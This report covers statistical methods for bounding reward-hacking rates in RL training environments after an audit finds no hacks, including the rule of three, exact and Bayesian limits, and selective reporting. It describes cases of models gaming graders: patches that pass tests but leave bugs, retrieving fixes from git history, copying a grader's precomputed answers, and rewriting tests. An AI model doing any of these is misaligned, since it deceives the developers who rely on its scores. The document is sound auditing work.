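# Statistical upper bounds on exploit rates when no reward hacks are observed

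## Reward exploits, audit episodes and a count of zero

Reward hacking is when an AI system earns a high score on a task without doing what the task's designers wanted. It arises mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers can look for reward hacking before training by having a model attempt the training tasks and checking what it did. If they find none, they can still calculate a statistical upper bound on how often it occurs. This bound is the highest rate of reward hacking at which an audit of the same size would have at least a 5% chance, by the usual convention, of finding none.

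### How a wrong patch earns full reward

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for the research group Epoch AI, describe the basic training loop. A model receives a task and a set of actions it can take, such as running code or clicking buttons. A grader scores the model's attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that successful strategies become more likely. GRPO, one such algorithm, compares several attempts at the same task. If one passes and the rest fail, the model shifts towards whatever the passing attempt did. This comparison does not distinguish a correct solution from a wrong one with the same score.

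In software repair tasks, the model gets a code repository and a description of a bug, edits the code and submits the edit as a patch. The reward is 1 if the project's tests pass and 0 if they don't. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write wrong patches that still pass the tests for 49 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. One of the tasks, in the web framework Django, concerns variables for encrypted connections. The wrong patch sets them only when the file names match those in the test, so the tests pass but the bug remains for users whose files have other names. If a model found this patch in training, it would get the same reward as for a correct one.

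An *environment* is one such task together with its starting state, tools and verifier. The *verifier* determines what reward an attempt earns, and can be a test suite, a language model that grades against a rubric, or a formula. The *policy* is the model, with its prompt and tools, that acts in the environment. An *episode*, also called a rollout, is one complete attempt. People use all of these terms loosely. Barber and Denain note that some people call a single container with one task an environment, while others mean a whole collection of containers, so a figure "per environment" could refer to either.

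The prompt counts as part of the policy because the same weights can cheat at a different rate under a different prompt. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in text games and found that five models cheated less when the prompt forbade it, but did not stop entirely.

### A flaw and its use

An *exploit* is a flaw in an environment that lets a policy earn reward without doing the intended task. The flaw exists even if no one runs a policy in that environment. A *hack* is an episode in which a policy uses an exploit.

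*Maco-RL* (2026), on reinforcement learning for agents, has a clear case of both an exploit and a hack. The exploit was that some of its software environments still contained the requested fix in the code's version history. The hack occurred on one Django task, when the model ran `git show`, retrieved the fix and then changed the function in question. The developers later removed the history, which eliminated the exploit for every policy.

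The verifier can also be flawed. In reinforcement learning experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the agent learned to embed increasingly complex code in its output, and the language model judge wrongly passed the results. The developers found this flaw only during training.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses notation that separates whether an exploit exists from how often a policy uses it. For a prompt x, A(x) is the set of responses that the verifier accepts, and H(x) is the subset of A(x) that is wrong. The environment contains an exploit exactly when H(x) is not empty. A policy π hacks with probability π(H(x) | x), the total probability it gives to responses in H(x). Because H(x) depends only on the task and the verifier, changing the policy does not affect it, but can move π(H(x) | x) from nearly zero to nearly one.

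*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode as a hack if the test reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. The environment has an arithmetic puzzle in one Python file and the test in another. The model can edit both, so it can solve the puzzle or rewrite the test. The researchers chose a puzzle because a computer can check the true answer exactly and with little computation. Most tasks have no such check (if they did, the developers would use it as the verifier), so an audit needs another way to detect hacks.

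The rule also misses exploits that produce a correct answer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to filter a 50 MB service log, but instead found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them. The answer was right, so the true reward is 1 even though the model hadn't done the task. For agents, H(x) therefore has to cover whole episodes, not just final answers.

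"Exploit" has a different meaning in these papers than in this report. Rajan calls the wrong patch the exploit, and Thaman's "exploit rate" is a share of runs, so it is a hack rate in this report's terms.

### What training does with an exploit

Missing an exploit can do more than waste one task, because a model that learns to hack may also behave worse elsewhere. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on coding problems with known exploits, such as ending the program before any test runs. The runs that learned to hack finished at a hack rate of about 100%. As they learned to hack, the models also did worse on separate tests of misconduct, including one in which the model can frame a human colleague for a compliance violation. Runs that never learned to hack showed no such change. The prompts hinted at the hacks, so the experiment is poor evidence of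 how fast a model would find an exploit unaided, but it is decent evidence of what happens after a model finds one.

Other exploits seem fairly harmless. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short programming tasks, once with their original sparse tests and once with far larger ones. Results on held-out tasks differed by 0.20 percentage points, even though about half of the false passes in training had rewarded genuinely wrong code. This result comes from small models, short runs of 400 steps, and gaps in test coverage that let honest-looking mistakes pass. Khalifa and colleagues saw both outcomes in one environment. Of eight off-the-shelf models, two learned to hack during reinforcement learning and the rest got better at the puzzle. The team then fine-tuned the resistant models on example solutions, 1.2% of which were hacks.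 After further reinforcement learning, one of these models hacked in 96% of episodes.

An auditor has no way of knowing which sort of exploit the audit missed.

### Three conditions behind a counted hack

An audit needs a *probing policy*, the policy that somebody runs in the environments to look for hacks, and a detector, which may be a script, a language model or a person reading logs. An episode adds one to the count of hacks only if the environment contains an exploit, the probing policy uses it in that episode, and the detector flags the episode. For an episode drawn at random, and leaving false alarms aside:

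P(flagged) = P(exploit present) × P(policy uses it, if present) × P(detector flags it, if used)

A count of zero can come from the failure of any one of these, and the count by itself gives no hint which.

A count of zero may mean that the environments contain no exploits, but that looks too optimistic as a starting assumption for a new set of environments. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three frontier models, told to cheat but not shown the verifier's code, attacked 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. A language-model judge, with humans auditing it, identified hacks in 409 of the tasks (22%). In Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the best-known of these benchmarks, 47 of 89 tasks were hacked. Some sets of environments may well have no exploits. In Rajan's audit, an automated attacker passed none of 61 scientific tasks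 by cheating, though that zero has the same three possible explanations.

A count of zero can also mean that the exploit exists but the policy doesn't use it. Roth and colleagues planted exploits in their games, including a hidden file containing the solution. The model grok-4.1-fast opened the file in 56.3% of trajectories (each trajectory is three games in a row), and gpt-5.4 never opened it. An auditor using gpt-5.4 as the probing policy would have counted zero uses of the file, although every environment was exploitable. A zero for one exploit doesn't imply a zero for another, since gpt-5.4 took advantage of planted bugs in the game code in 28% of trajectories.

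A count of zero can also mean that the policy hacked and the detector missed it. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested language models as detectors on 517 human-verified episodes spanning 54 categories of hack. GPT-5.2 caught 45% of the hacks when it judged each episode alone and 63% when it could compare episodes. Detection can work much better when the task designers also write the detection rules. Thaman reread 50 runs that such rules had cleared and found no missed hacks, though that is a small sample.

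### An audit with nothing flagged

Suppose a team has 200 environments it wants to train on. To audit them, the team runs a probing policy 15 times in each environment, for a total of 3,000 episodes, and its detector flags none of them. The team now has a *clean record*, meaning a set of audit episodes in which the detector found no hack.

The true hack rate could be above zero even though no hacks were observed in 3,000 episodes, and a thousand more episodes might turn one up. It is therefore more useful to ask which hack rates would probably have produced the same record than to estimate the rate as 0/3,000. The table works through five possible rates, assuming that episodes are independent.

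| Exploitable environments (of 200) | Hacks per episode in those environments | Share of hacks the detector flags | Expected hacks in the audit | Expected flags | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | any | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | none | any | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 4 | 10% | 5% | 6 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 40 | 5% | 50% | 30 | 15 | about 1 in 4 million |

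If 40 environments are exploitable, a hack is possible in 600 of the 3,000 episodes. Those 40 are a fifth of the set, close to the share that deliberate attackers found exploitable among the 1,860 command-line tasks. If the policy hacks in one in a thousand of the 600 episodes and the detector flags half of the hacks, each episode has a 0.05% chance of a flag. The chance that the audit flags no hacks is then 0.9995 to the power of 600, or 74%.

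The states that fit the record call for different responses. If there are 100 exploits that the probing policy never uses, the trouble starts when a more capable policy, or the same one after some training, begins to use them. If there are four exploits and a poor detector, the logs already contain about six hacks, and a second reading with better tools would probably find some. The team can rule out the last row, because a clean record would be extremely unlikely with 40 exploitable environments, a hack in one of every twenty episodes there and a detector that catches half. More generally, a count of zero excludes combinations in which the product of the three probabilities is large.

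To decide whether to start training, the owner of the 200 environments needs to know how high the hack rate could be before 3,000 episodes without a flag would be surprising, and whether she could accept that rate in a training run, where the policy keeps changing. The first question is easier to answer, at least if we assume for now that the detector misses nothing and the episodes are independent.

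## Computing the bound from a clean record

The per-episode rate p is the probability that a randomly drawn episode is a hack, so an episode is not a hack with probability 1 − p. If the n episodes are independent, the probability that none of them is a hack is (1 − p)^n.

With 3,000 episodes, that probability is 74% at a hack rate of 0.01%, 5% at 0.1%, and about 1 in 12 trillion at 1%. So a clean record is overwhelming evidence against a rate of 1% and hardly any evidence against 0.01%. To find the upper bound, set the probability of a clean record to 5%:

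(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 3,000 the answer is 0.0998%, or about one hack in 1,000 episodes.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the same formula for small clinical trials, with any error level α in place of 0.05. In their example, up to 31% of patients on an initial dose of the cancer drug cisplatin lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients take cisplatin with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the upper bound on the rate of hearing loss is 28% at 90% confidence. This result is enough to justify a larger trial of the treatment but far from enough to call it harmless, an inference Carter and Woolson warn against.

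### The rule of three

There is a shortcut that needs no calculator. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 2.996 and

p ≈ 3/n

The expected number of hacks in n episodes is np, so the 3 in the bound 3/n is an expected count of hacks. An audit that would find three hacks on average finds none about 5% of the time. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, conclude that after no events in n patients, three events in another n would be quite possible.

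The 3/n rule always gives a value slightly above the exact bound, so it errs on the side of caution. The difference is negligible at 3,000 episodes, but for the 15 episodes in a single environment, the rule gives 20% and the exact formula gives 18%. Richard Browne, in a letter published in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, proposed 3/(n + 1.7), which is within about 1% of the exact value when n is at least 3.

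The rule of three comes from medicine, where Carter and Woolson credit it to a 1981 article by Lewis on how many patients are needed to monitor a drug already on the market. The usual citation is Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) brought the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for keyhole operations. It examined published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12% depending on the series, which by the rule of three implies roughly 750 and 25 patients. One of the reports had called the keyhole technique the method of choice for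 appendectomy. Eypasch and colleagues considered such statements premature or even irresponsible when they rest on a single study.

### How many episodes a bound requires

Solving the first equation for n gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05. Since ln(0.01) is about −4.6, the rule of three's approximate bound of 3/n becomes 4.6/n, and the bound in the running audit example rises from 0.10% to 0.15%.

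| Upper bound on the hack rate | Clean episodes needed, 95% confidence | Clean episodes needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same figure of 2,995 for a different problem, bounding how often a detector of AI-written text wrongly flags a human author's work. The audit of 200 environments has five more episodes than that.

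Making the bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many episodes, while moving from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more. If each episode is a long agentic task, running the number of episodes in the last row may be infeasible.

The table also leaves out the chance that an acceptable set of environments fails the audit. Its episode counts assume that no hacks are observed, but such a set may well produce one. Suppose the true rate is 0.05%, half the target of 0.1%. An audit of 2,995 episodes then has only a 22% chance of finding no hacks. For that chance to be 90%, the true rate would have to be about 0.0035%, nearly 30 times lower than the target. A team that expects a low but nonzero rate should therefore plan a larger audit and decide in advance how many hacks it will tolerate.

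### Two-sided limits and standard errors

Statistical software often gives a higher bound for the same data because it reports a two-sided interval. The exact method for binomial counts, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, usually comes as a two-sided 95% interval, with a 2.5% error probability assigned to each end. The upper end then solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, and since ln(0.025) is −3.69, it is about 3.7/n. For 3,000 clean episodes that is 0.123%, against 0.0998% for the one-sided 95% bound. Both are correct. When the count is zero, the lower end is also zero, so its 2.5% goes unused and the upper end is a one-sided bound at 97.5% confidence. An auditor who cares only about how high the rate could be doesn't need the two-sided interval, but she should state which limit she used. Otherwise a reader comparing two audits may think one system is safer when the audits only used different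 limits.

The interval taught in introductory statistics courses is misleading when an audit finds no hacks. It takes the observed share of hacks, p̂, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). With no hacks, p̂ and the standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. This happens because the formula estimates the spread from the observed share instead of the true rate. At a true rate of 0.05%, the share of hacks would vary between audits of this size with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, but the formula would give a standard error of 0 for any audit that found none. Jovanovic and Zalenski (1997), in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, note that the common approximate methods cannot handle a count of zero and that clinical studies often report no interval at all in this case.

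The formula still fails when there is one hack. With 1 hack in 3,000 episodes, its interval runs from below zero to 0.099%, so its upper end is slightly lower than the exact bound for no hacks. The exact one-sided bound for one hack is 0.16%.

### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% describes the method. Suppose many teams each audit 3,000 episodes and compute an exact bound, regardless of how many hacks they find. On average, the bound will be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of audits, whatever the true rates are. For any one clean audit, either the true rate is at most 0.0998%, or it is higher and the audit had less than a 5% chance of finding no hacks.

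A 95% upper bound of 0.1% does not mean there is a 95% probability that the hack rate is below 0.1%, as Mandap and colleagues say explicitly. Suppose 1,000 sets of environments each have a hack rate of 0.15%, and each set gets an audit of 3,000 episodes. About 11 audits would find no hacks, and each of those would give an upper bound of 0.1%, which is below the true rate. The method still meets its 95% confidence level, because the bound is wrong in only 1.1% of the audits. But none of the sets with clean records has a rate below 0.1%. If none of the 1,000 sets had contained an exploit, every clean record would have come from a set with a rate below 0.1%. Calculating the probability that the rate is below 0.1% therefore requires prior knowledge of how common high rates are among such environments.

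The same mistake is common with p-values. A clean record of 3,000 episodes gives a p-value of just under 0.05 against the hypothesis that the hack rate is 0.1% or more. Some readers take a p-value to be the probability that the hypothesis is true, which CTSpedia's *Common Biostatistical Problems and the Best Practices that Prevent Them* lists as a misinterpretation.

A finite run of clean episodes can justify saying that p is below some small threshold, but never that p is 0, so the upper bound never reaches zero. This is the central point of Chang (2026), *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*. For a finite batch, inspecting every item could in principle establish that none is defective. But after a clean sample, confidence in zero defects cannot exceed the fraction of the batch sampled, as Wright (1990) shows in *When Zero Defectives Appear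 in a Sample*. Someone who inspects 40 of 200 items and finds no defect can be at most 20% confident that all 200 are sound.

The bound is also a poor estimate of the rate, since it is the highest rate the data don't rule out. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects to using the rule of three this way because the pessimism compounds when several bounds are combined. For example, if the audit's 200 environments are split into ten groups of 20, with 300 clean episodes in each group, every group gets a bound of 1%. The average of the ten bounds is also 1%, although the pooled record supports a bound of 0.1%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, likewise warn that choosing an upper 95% bound to be conservative may backfire when the number is used in further calculations.

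### Episodes that no longer count

The formula assumes that all n episodes come from the environments, policy and detector that the claim is about. Teams often edit environments during an audit, and they can easily keep adding episodes to the same total after an edit. Suppose the team had rewritten a grader shared by all 200 environments after episode 1,800. The earlier episodes would be evidence about the old grader, so only the last 1,200 would count towards the new one, and the bound would be 0.25%. If the team had edited just ten environments, it could discard the 150 episodes from those environments and run 150 new ones.

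The count resets even when the edit was a repair, because a repair can introduce a new exploit that the old episodes couldn't have revealed. A new prompt for the probing policy also resets the count, because the prompt is part of the policy. If the team improves the detector, it can run the new version over the stored logs and keep the episodes.

### Stopping and restarting

If an audit finds no hacks, the bound for its n holds even if the team set no target size, watched the results arrive and stopped when the budget ran out. Mandap and colleagues require the audit size to be fixed before anyone sees the outcomes, and they are right for the general method, which must also handle counts above zero. With a clean record, the bound can be wrong only if the audit has stayed clean past the point where the chance of staying clean had dropped below 5%, and that happens in fewer than 5% of audits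 whatever the stopping rule. A simulation on the blog Decision Science News supports this. It applied the rule of three to the clean stretch before the first event, at true rates of 0.1% to 0.3%, and reported that almost all of the bounds it plotted lay above the true rate.

The protection disappears when the team can choose where the stretch begins. If a hack turns up at episode 1,400, for example, the team might dismiss it as a fluke and restart the count from zero. At a true rate of 0.2%, only about 1 in 400 audits of 3,000 episodes is clean, but a team that restarts after every hack will eventually get 3,000 clean episodes in a row, after about 200,000 episodes on average. At a true rate of 0.1%, this takes about 19,000 episodes on average. Anyone who sees only the final stretch will compute a bound of 0.1% in both cases.

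The simplest remedy is to fix n in advance and report every episode and every hack. If the team wants to check the results as it goes and stop when it likes, it needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each episode, with a 95% probability that every interval contains the true rate. Chang explains that these intervals remain valid under any stopping rule.

Repairs complicate this, since the team should restart the audit after a real repair. But if the repairs don't work, the team is just restarting until it gets a clean record by chance. It can guard against this by setting a maximum number of rounds in advance and dividing the 5% error probability among them. With five rounds, each gets 1%, so a clean record of 3,000 episodes in the final round supports a bound of 4.6/3,000, or about 0.15%. The chance that any of the five rounds yields a false bound is then at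 most 5%.

### Clean audits that reach the public

The same problem as restarting can arise across teams, even if no one acts in bad faith. Suppose 20 vendors each sell a set of environments with a true hack rate of 0.1%, and each audits its set with 3,000 episodes. Each audit has a 5% chance of coming out clean, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If vendors publish only clean audits, a buyer will probably see at least one clean record and no hacks. If all 20 published, she would see about 60 hacks in 60,000 episodes and could estimate the rate fairly well. Drug trials have the same problem, since adverse events are selectively reported, according to a post on the BMJ's blog.

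A buyer who knows that 20 audits took place can correct the bound by dividing the 5% by 20. The bound becomes ln(20/0.05)/3,000, or 0.20%, twice the uncorrected figure. Usually she doesn't know how many there were, so she has to ask the vendor, ideally also requesting a plan dated before the first episode.

Selection can also happen within a single audit. Suppose the detector distinguishes 20 kinds of hack, flags several cases of edited tests, and flags none of the other 19 kinds. The report then features the 19 zeros. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) studies bounds that hold for all unseen categories at once. It starts from the same correction, ln(M/0.05)/n for M categories, and M has to include the kinds that did appear. If M counts only the empty categories, the bound fails more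 than 5% of the time, because the data determined which categories those were. The 200-environment audit doesn't need this correction because its detector flagged no hacks at all. The rate of any one kind cannot exceed the rate of all kinds together, so the single bound of 0.1% covers each kind.

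## Adding prior knowledge with Bayesian bounds

To calculate the probability that the hack rate is below 0.1% given a clean record, the auditor needs a *prior distribution*, which assigns a probability to each possible rate before the audit. Bayes' theorem multiplies each rate's prior probability by the chance that this rate would produce a clean record, then rescales the products so they add up to 1. The result is the *posterior distribution*, which gives a probability for any claim about the rate.

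The choice of prior can change the posterior a lot when an audit finds no hacks, but most reasonable priors lead to nearly the same posterior when it finds dozens.

### The Beta prior

The usual prior for a rate p is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Its density is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The auditor chooses a and b, both positive. One can think of them as imaginary data, a hacks and b clean episodes that she saw before the audit began, and the mean of the distribution is a/(a + b). A clean record of n episodes has probability (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the density by this only raises the exponent of (1 − p), so the posterior is another Beta distribution:

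Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a, b + n)

The audit adds n to b and leaves a unchanged. Kerman (2011) observes in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* that a zero count provides no evidence that the rate differs from zero, so any such evidence has to come from the prior.

The Bayesian counterpart of the upper bound is the posterior's 95th percentile, here called the 95% limit. For large n, this limit is roughly a constant divided by n, where the constant depends on a.

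| Prior | 95% limit, roughly | 95% limit for n = 3,000 | Posterior mean for n = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 3.0/n | 0.0998% | 0.033% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 1.9/n | 0.064% | 0.017% |
| Kerman's "neutral" prior, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 1.5/n | 0.049% | 0.011% |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | none | none | none |

Under the uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally probable. Its exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is the classical bound for one extra clean episode, so the Bayesian and classical bounds agree to three significant figures here. The Jeffreys prior comes from a general rule for constructing priors and puts more weight near 0 and 100%.

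The Haldane prior is the limiting case in which the imaginary data shrink to zero. It fails when no hacks are observed, even though it seems like the most neutral choice. After n clean episodes, the posterior density would be proportional to (1 − p)^(n − 1)/p. The area under this curve is infinite because 1/p grows too fast near zero, so the density can't be rescaled to integrate to 1, and there is no valid posterior from which to compute an upper bound.

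Replacing the zeros with small numbers avoids the infinity but gives absurdly low limits. With Beta(0.01, 0.01), the 95% limit is about 0.6% after a single clean episode and about one in 900,000 after 3,000. This happens because the prior puts nearly all its probability very close to 0 or very close to 1, and one clean episode nearly rules out the rates near 1, leaving most of the probability near 0.

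### Which prior can an auditor defend?

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008) examine the case of zero events in *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*. According to Kerman, they criticise priors with a or b below 1, especially close to 0, because these priors influence the posterior too much. This criticism applies to the Jeffreys prior as well as the Haldane prior. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), the same three statisticians support the uniform prior among non-informative priors.

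Kerman thinks the uniform prior is too pessimistic. If a large audit found exactly one hack, the uniform prior would give a 74% posterior probability that the true rate is above the observed share, while his Beta(1/3, 1/3) prior would split the probability about evenly above and below it. But an even split is impossible when the audit finds no hacks, since no rate lies below zero. Kerman accepts that his prior has no special justification in that case, and calls the posterior percentiles essentially arbitrary unless the prior contains some real information.

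In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback reject all of these priors, because a symmetric prior gives a 50% probability to rates above one half, which hardly anyone believes about a rare event. They prefer a prior based on what the analyst already knows. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging, which caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused 15 per 10,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, 12 times the old rate. They instead choose a prior whose mean is the old rate, with a 95% chance that the new rate is below five times that. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits these conditions and lowers the 95% upper bound to 0.11%.

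This improvement is probably too big to get from two modest-sounding judgements. Kerman repeated the exercise for a rate of 2 in 1,400 and found two Beta distributions with the required mean and 95th percentile, Beta(0.042, 29.38) and Beta(0.224, 156.4). If the auditor of the 200 environments had made the same two judgements about hacks, then after 3,000 clean episodes the first prior would give a 95% limit of 0.007% and the second would give 0.035%. The second limit is five times the first, although both priors fit her judgements equally well.

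The uniform prior is the easiest to defend for a published bound. Its limit is also a valid confidence bound to within rounding, so a reader who rejects the prior can still accept the number. The Jeffreys limit is not a valid confidence bound. At a true rate of 0.07%, about 12% of audits of this size would find no reward hacks, and the Jeffreys limit for each of them would be 0.064%, below the true rate.

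An informative prior makes more sense for the team's own decisions, provided the team states how much imaginary data the prior adds. Beta(1, 999) makes this easy to see because it works like 999 extra clean episodes. Under this prior, there is a 95% probability before the audit that the rate is below 0.3%, and 3,000 clean episodes lower that limit to 0.075%. The team can then ask whether its earlier experience with similar environments should count a third as much as the audit.

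### Predicting the next episodes

The posterior also gives the chance that further episodes will be clean, assuming that the environments and the policy stay the same. At a known rate p, the next m episodes are all clean with probability (1 − p)^m. Averaging this over the posterior from a uniform prior gives

P(next m episodes clean) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 3,000 clean episodes, the chance that the next 300 are also clean is 91%. For the next 3,000 it is 50%, and for the next million it is 0.3%. After a clean audit of almost any size, a second audit of the same size has about a 50% chance of also being clean. If the rate were exactly at the upper bound, that chance would be only 5%. The predicted chance is higher because most of the posterior lies well below the bound.

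The forecast also depends on the prior. For a prior with first parameter a, the probability that a second audit is clean is roughly (n/(n + m))^a, so the Jeffreys prior (a = 1/2) gives 71% when both audits are the same size.

For a single further episode, the formula gives a 1 in 3,002 chance of a hack, which is the posterior mean. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety framework behind a BMW driving system, uses the same estimate in a simplified example with illustrative numbers. Three sensors miss a pedestrian in 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 encounters, so their estimated miss rates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake in about 1.1 of 100,000 encounters. Using 95% upper bounds instead of these estimated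 miss rates would make that figure nearly six times as high.

An upper bound can also make a calculation err in the less cautious direction. Winkler, Smith and Fryback became interested in zero counts when Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. They needed the test's false-positive rate to work out the chance that she was ill. Using the "conservative" rule-of-three bound for that rate gave a 1.8% chance of illness, compared with 5.3% using the posterior mean from a Beta(1, 999) prior.

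### Could the rate be exactly zero?

A team would often like to conclude that its environments contain no exploits at all, which would make p exactly 0. The Beta priors above cannot support this conclusion because they are continuous and so give zero probability to any single value of p. The probability that p is exactly 0 therefore remains zero, however many clean episodes the team observes.

The remedy is to give p = 0 its own probability, called a *point mass*, and spread the rest over the positive rates. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024), in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, credit Jeffreys with recognizing more than 100 years ago that a point mass might be needed.

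Suppose the team gives p = 0 a prior probability of 0.5. If p = 0, a clean record is certain. Let M be the average chance of a clean record over the positive rates, weighted by their prior. Then

P(p = 0 | clean record) = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5M) = 1/(1 + M)

If the positive rates have a uniform prior, M is the integral of (1 − p)^3000 from 0 to 1, which is 1/3,001. The posterior probability of a zero rate is then 3,001/3,002, or 99.97%.

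Now suppose the prior over positive rates is log-uniform from one in a million to 1, so that each tenfold range of rates is equally probable. The density is 1/(13.8p), where 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. The integral of (1 − p)^3000/p over that range is 5.23, so M is 5.23/13.8 = 0.379, and the posterior probability of a zero rate is 1/1.379, or about 73%.

The two priors differ mainly in how much probability they give to rates too small for the audit to detect.

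| Hack rate, if above zero | Share of uniform prior | Share of log-uniform prior | Chance of 3,000 clean episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% to 0.001% | 0.0009% | 17% | 97% to 99.7% |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.009% | 17% | 74% to 97% |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.09% | 17% | 5% to 74% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9% | 17% | at most 5% |
| 1% to 100% | 99% | 33% | practically none |

Under the uniform prior, a nonzero exploit rate is almost certain to be above 1%. A clean record makes rates that high very unlikely, so most of the probability shifts to zero. The log-uniform prior gives a nonzero rate a one-third chance of being below 0.01%, and rates that low usually produce a clean record too. The audit can barely distinguish them from zero, so they keep most of their prior probability.

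The 99.97% therefore depends on a uniform prior, which is hard to believe for this audit. If only one of the 200 environments had an exploit, the rate across the whole set would be at most 0.5%, even if the policy used the exploit every time. The uniform prior gives rates that low a probability of only 0.5%.

The log-uniform figure also has a weakness, because it depends on the lowest rate that the prior allows, which nobody can check. Lowering that minimum from one in a million to one in a billion reduces the figure from 73% to 63%. Keeping the original minimum and running 27,000 more clean episodes, for ten times as many in total, changes the figure by about as much, raising it to 82%.

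If the true rate is zero, extra data also doesn't settle which prior over positive rates was better. Bayesian Spectacles' *Another Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition* shows that when the true rate is exactly 0 or 1, tiny differences between priors can make unlimited differences to how well they predict the data. In the audit, the Jeffreys prior gives the clean record about 31 times the probability that the uniform prior does. After 30,000 clean episodes, the ratio would be 98, and it would keep growing with more.

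The two calculations agree much more closely on a weaker claim, that the rate is at most 0.1%. The probability of this is 99.998% with the uniform prior and 99.93% with the log-uniform one. The 50% that the team initially put on a rate of zero raises both figures, but the clean record does test this claim.

Even if p = 0 is well supported, there might be exploits that the probing policy never uses. The probability that no exploit exists is therefore at most the probability that p = 0, and may be far lower.

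### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few auditors could justify a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible hack rate, but many could defend a single statement, such as "there is a 50% chance that the hack rate is at most 0.01%". *Conservative Bayesian inference* starts from one such statement, considers every prior that agrees with it, and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give to the final claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, argues that a complete prior usually adds assumptions that nobody has justified, and that the conclusion is very sensitive to those assumptions when the tests find no failures.

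The statement has two numbers, a target rate ε and a probability θ that the true rate is at most ε. The auditor wants to know how confident she can be, after n clean episodes, that the rate is at most some higher bound b. (From here on, b is this bound, not the parameter of a Beta prior.)

To find the worst prior, consider where it could put its probability. A share θ must go to rates between 0 and ε, all of which make the claim true. A clean record supports a rate less the higher it is, so this share helps the claim least if it all sits at ε. The remaining 1 − θ must go to rates above ε. It does the most damage at a rate that makes the claim false but is still as likely as possible to produce a clean record, which is a rate just above b. So the worst prior has only two possible rates, and Bayes' theorem gives

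confidence that p ≤ b = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

With θ = 0.5, ε = 0.01%, b = 0.1% and n = 3,000, the chance of a clean record is 0.9999^3000 = 0.741 at the target rate ε and 0.999^3000 = 0.050 at the bound b. The two halves of the prior cancel because they are equal, so the confidence is 0.741/(0.741 + 0.050), or about 94%. Any other prior that satisfies the auditor's statement would give at least this much confidence.

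| Prior confidence θ that the rate is at most 0.01% | Confidence that it is at most 0.1%, after 3,000 clean episodes | Clean episodes needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 5,710 |
| 30% | 86% | 4,211 |
| 50% | 94% | 3,270 |
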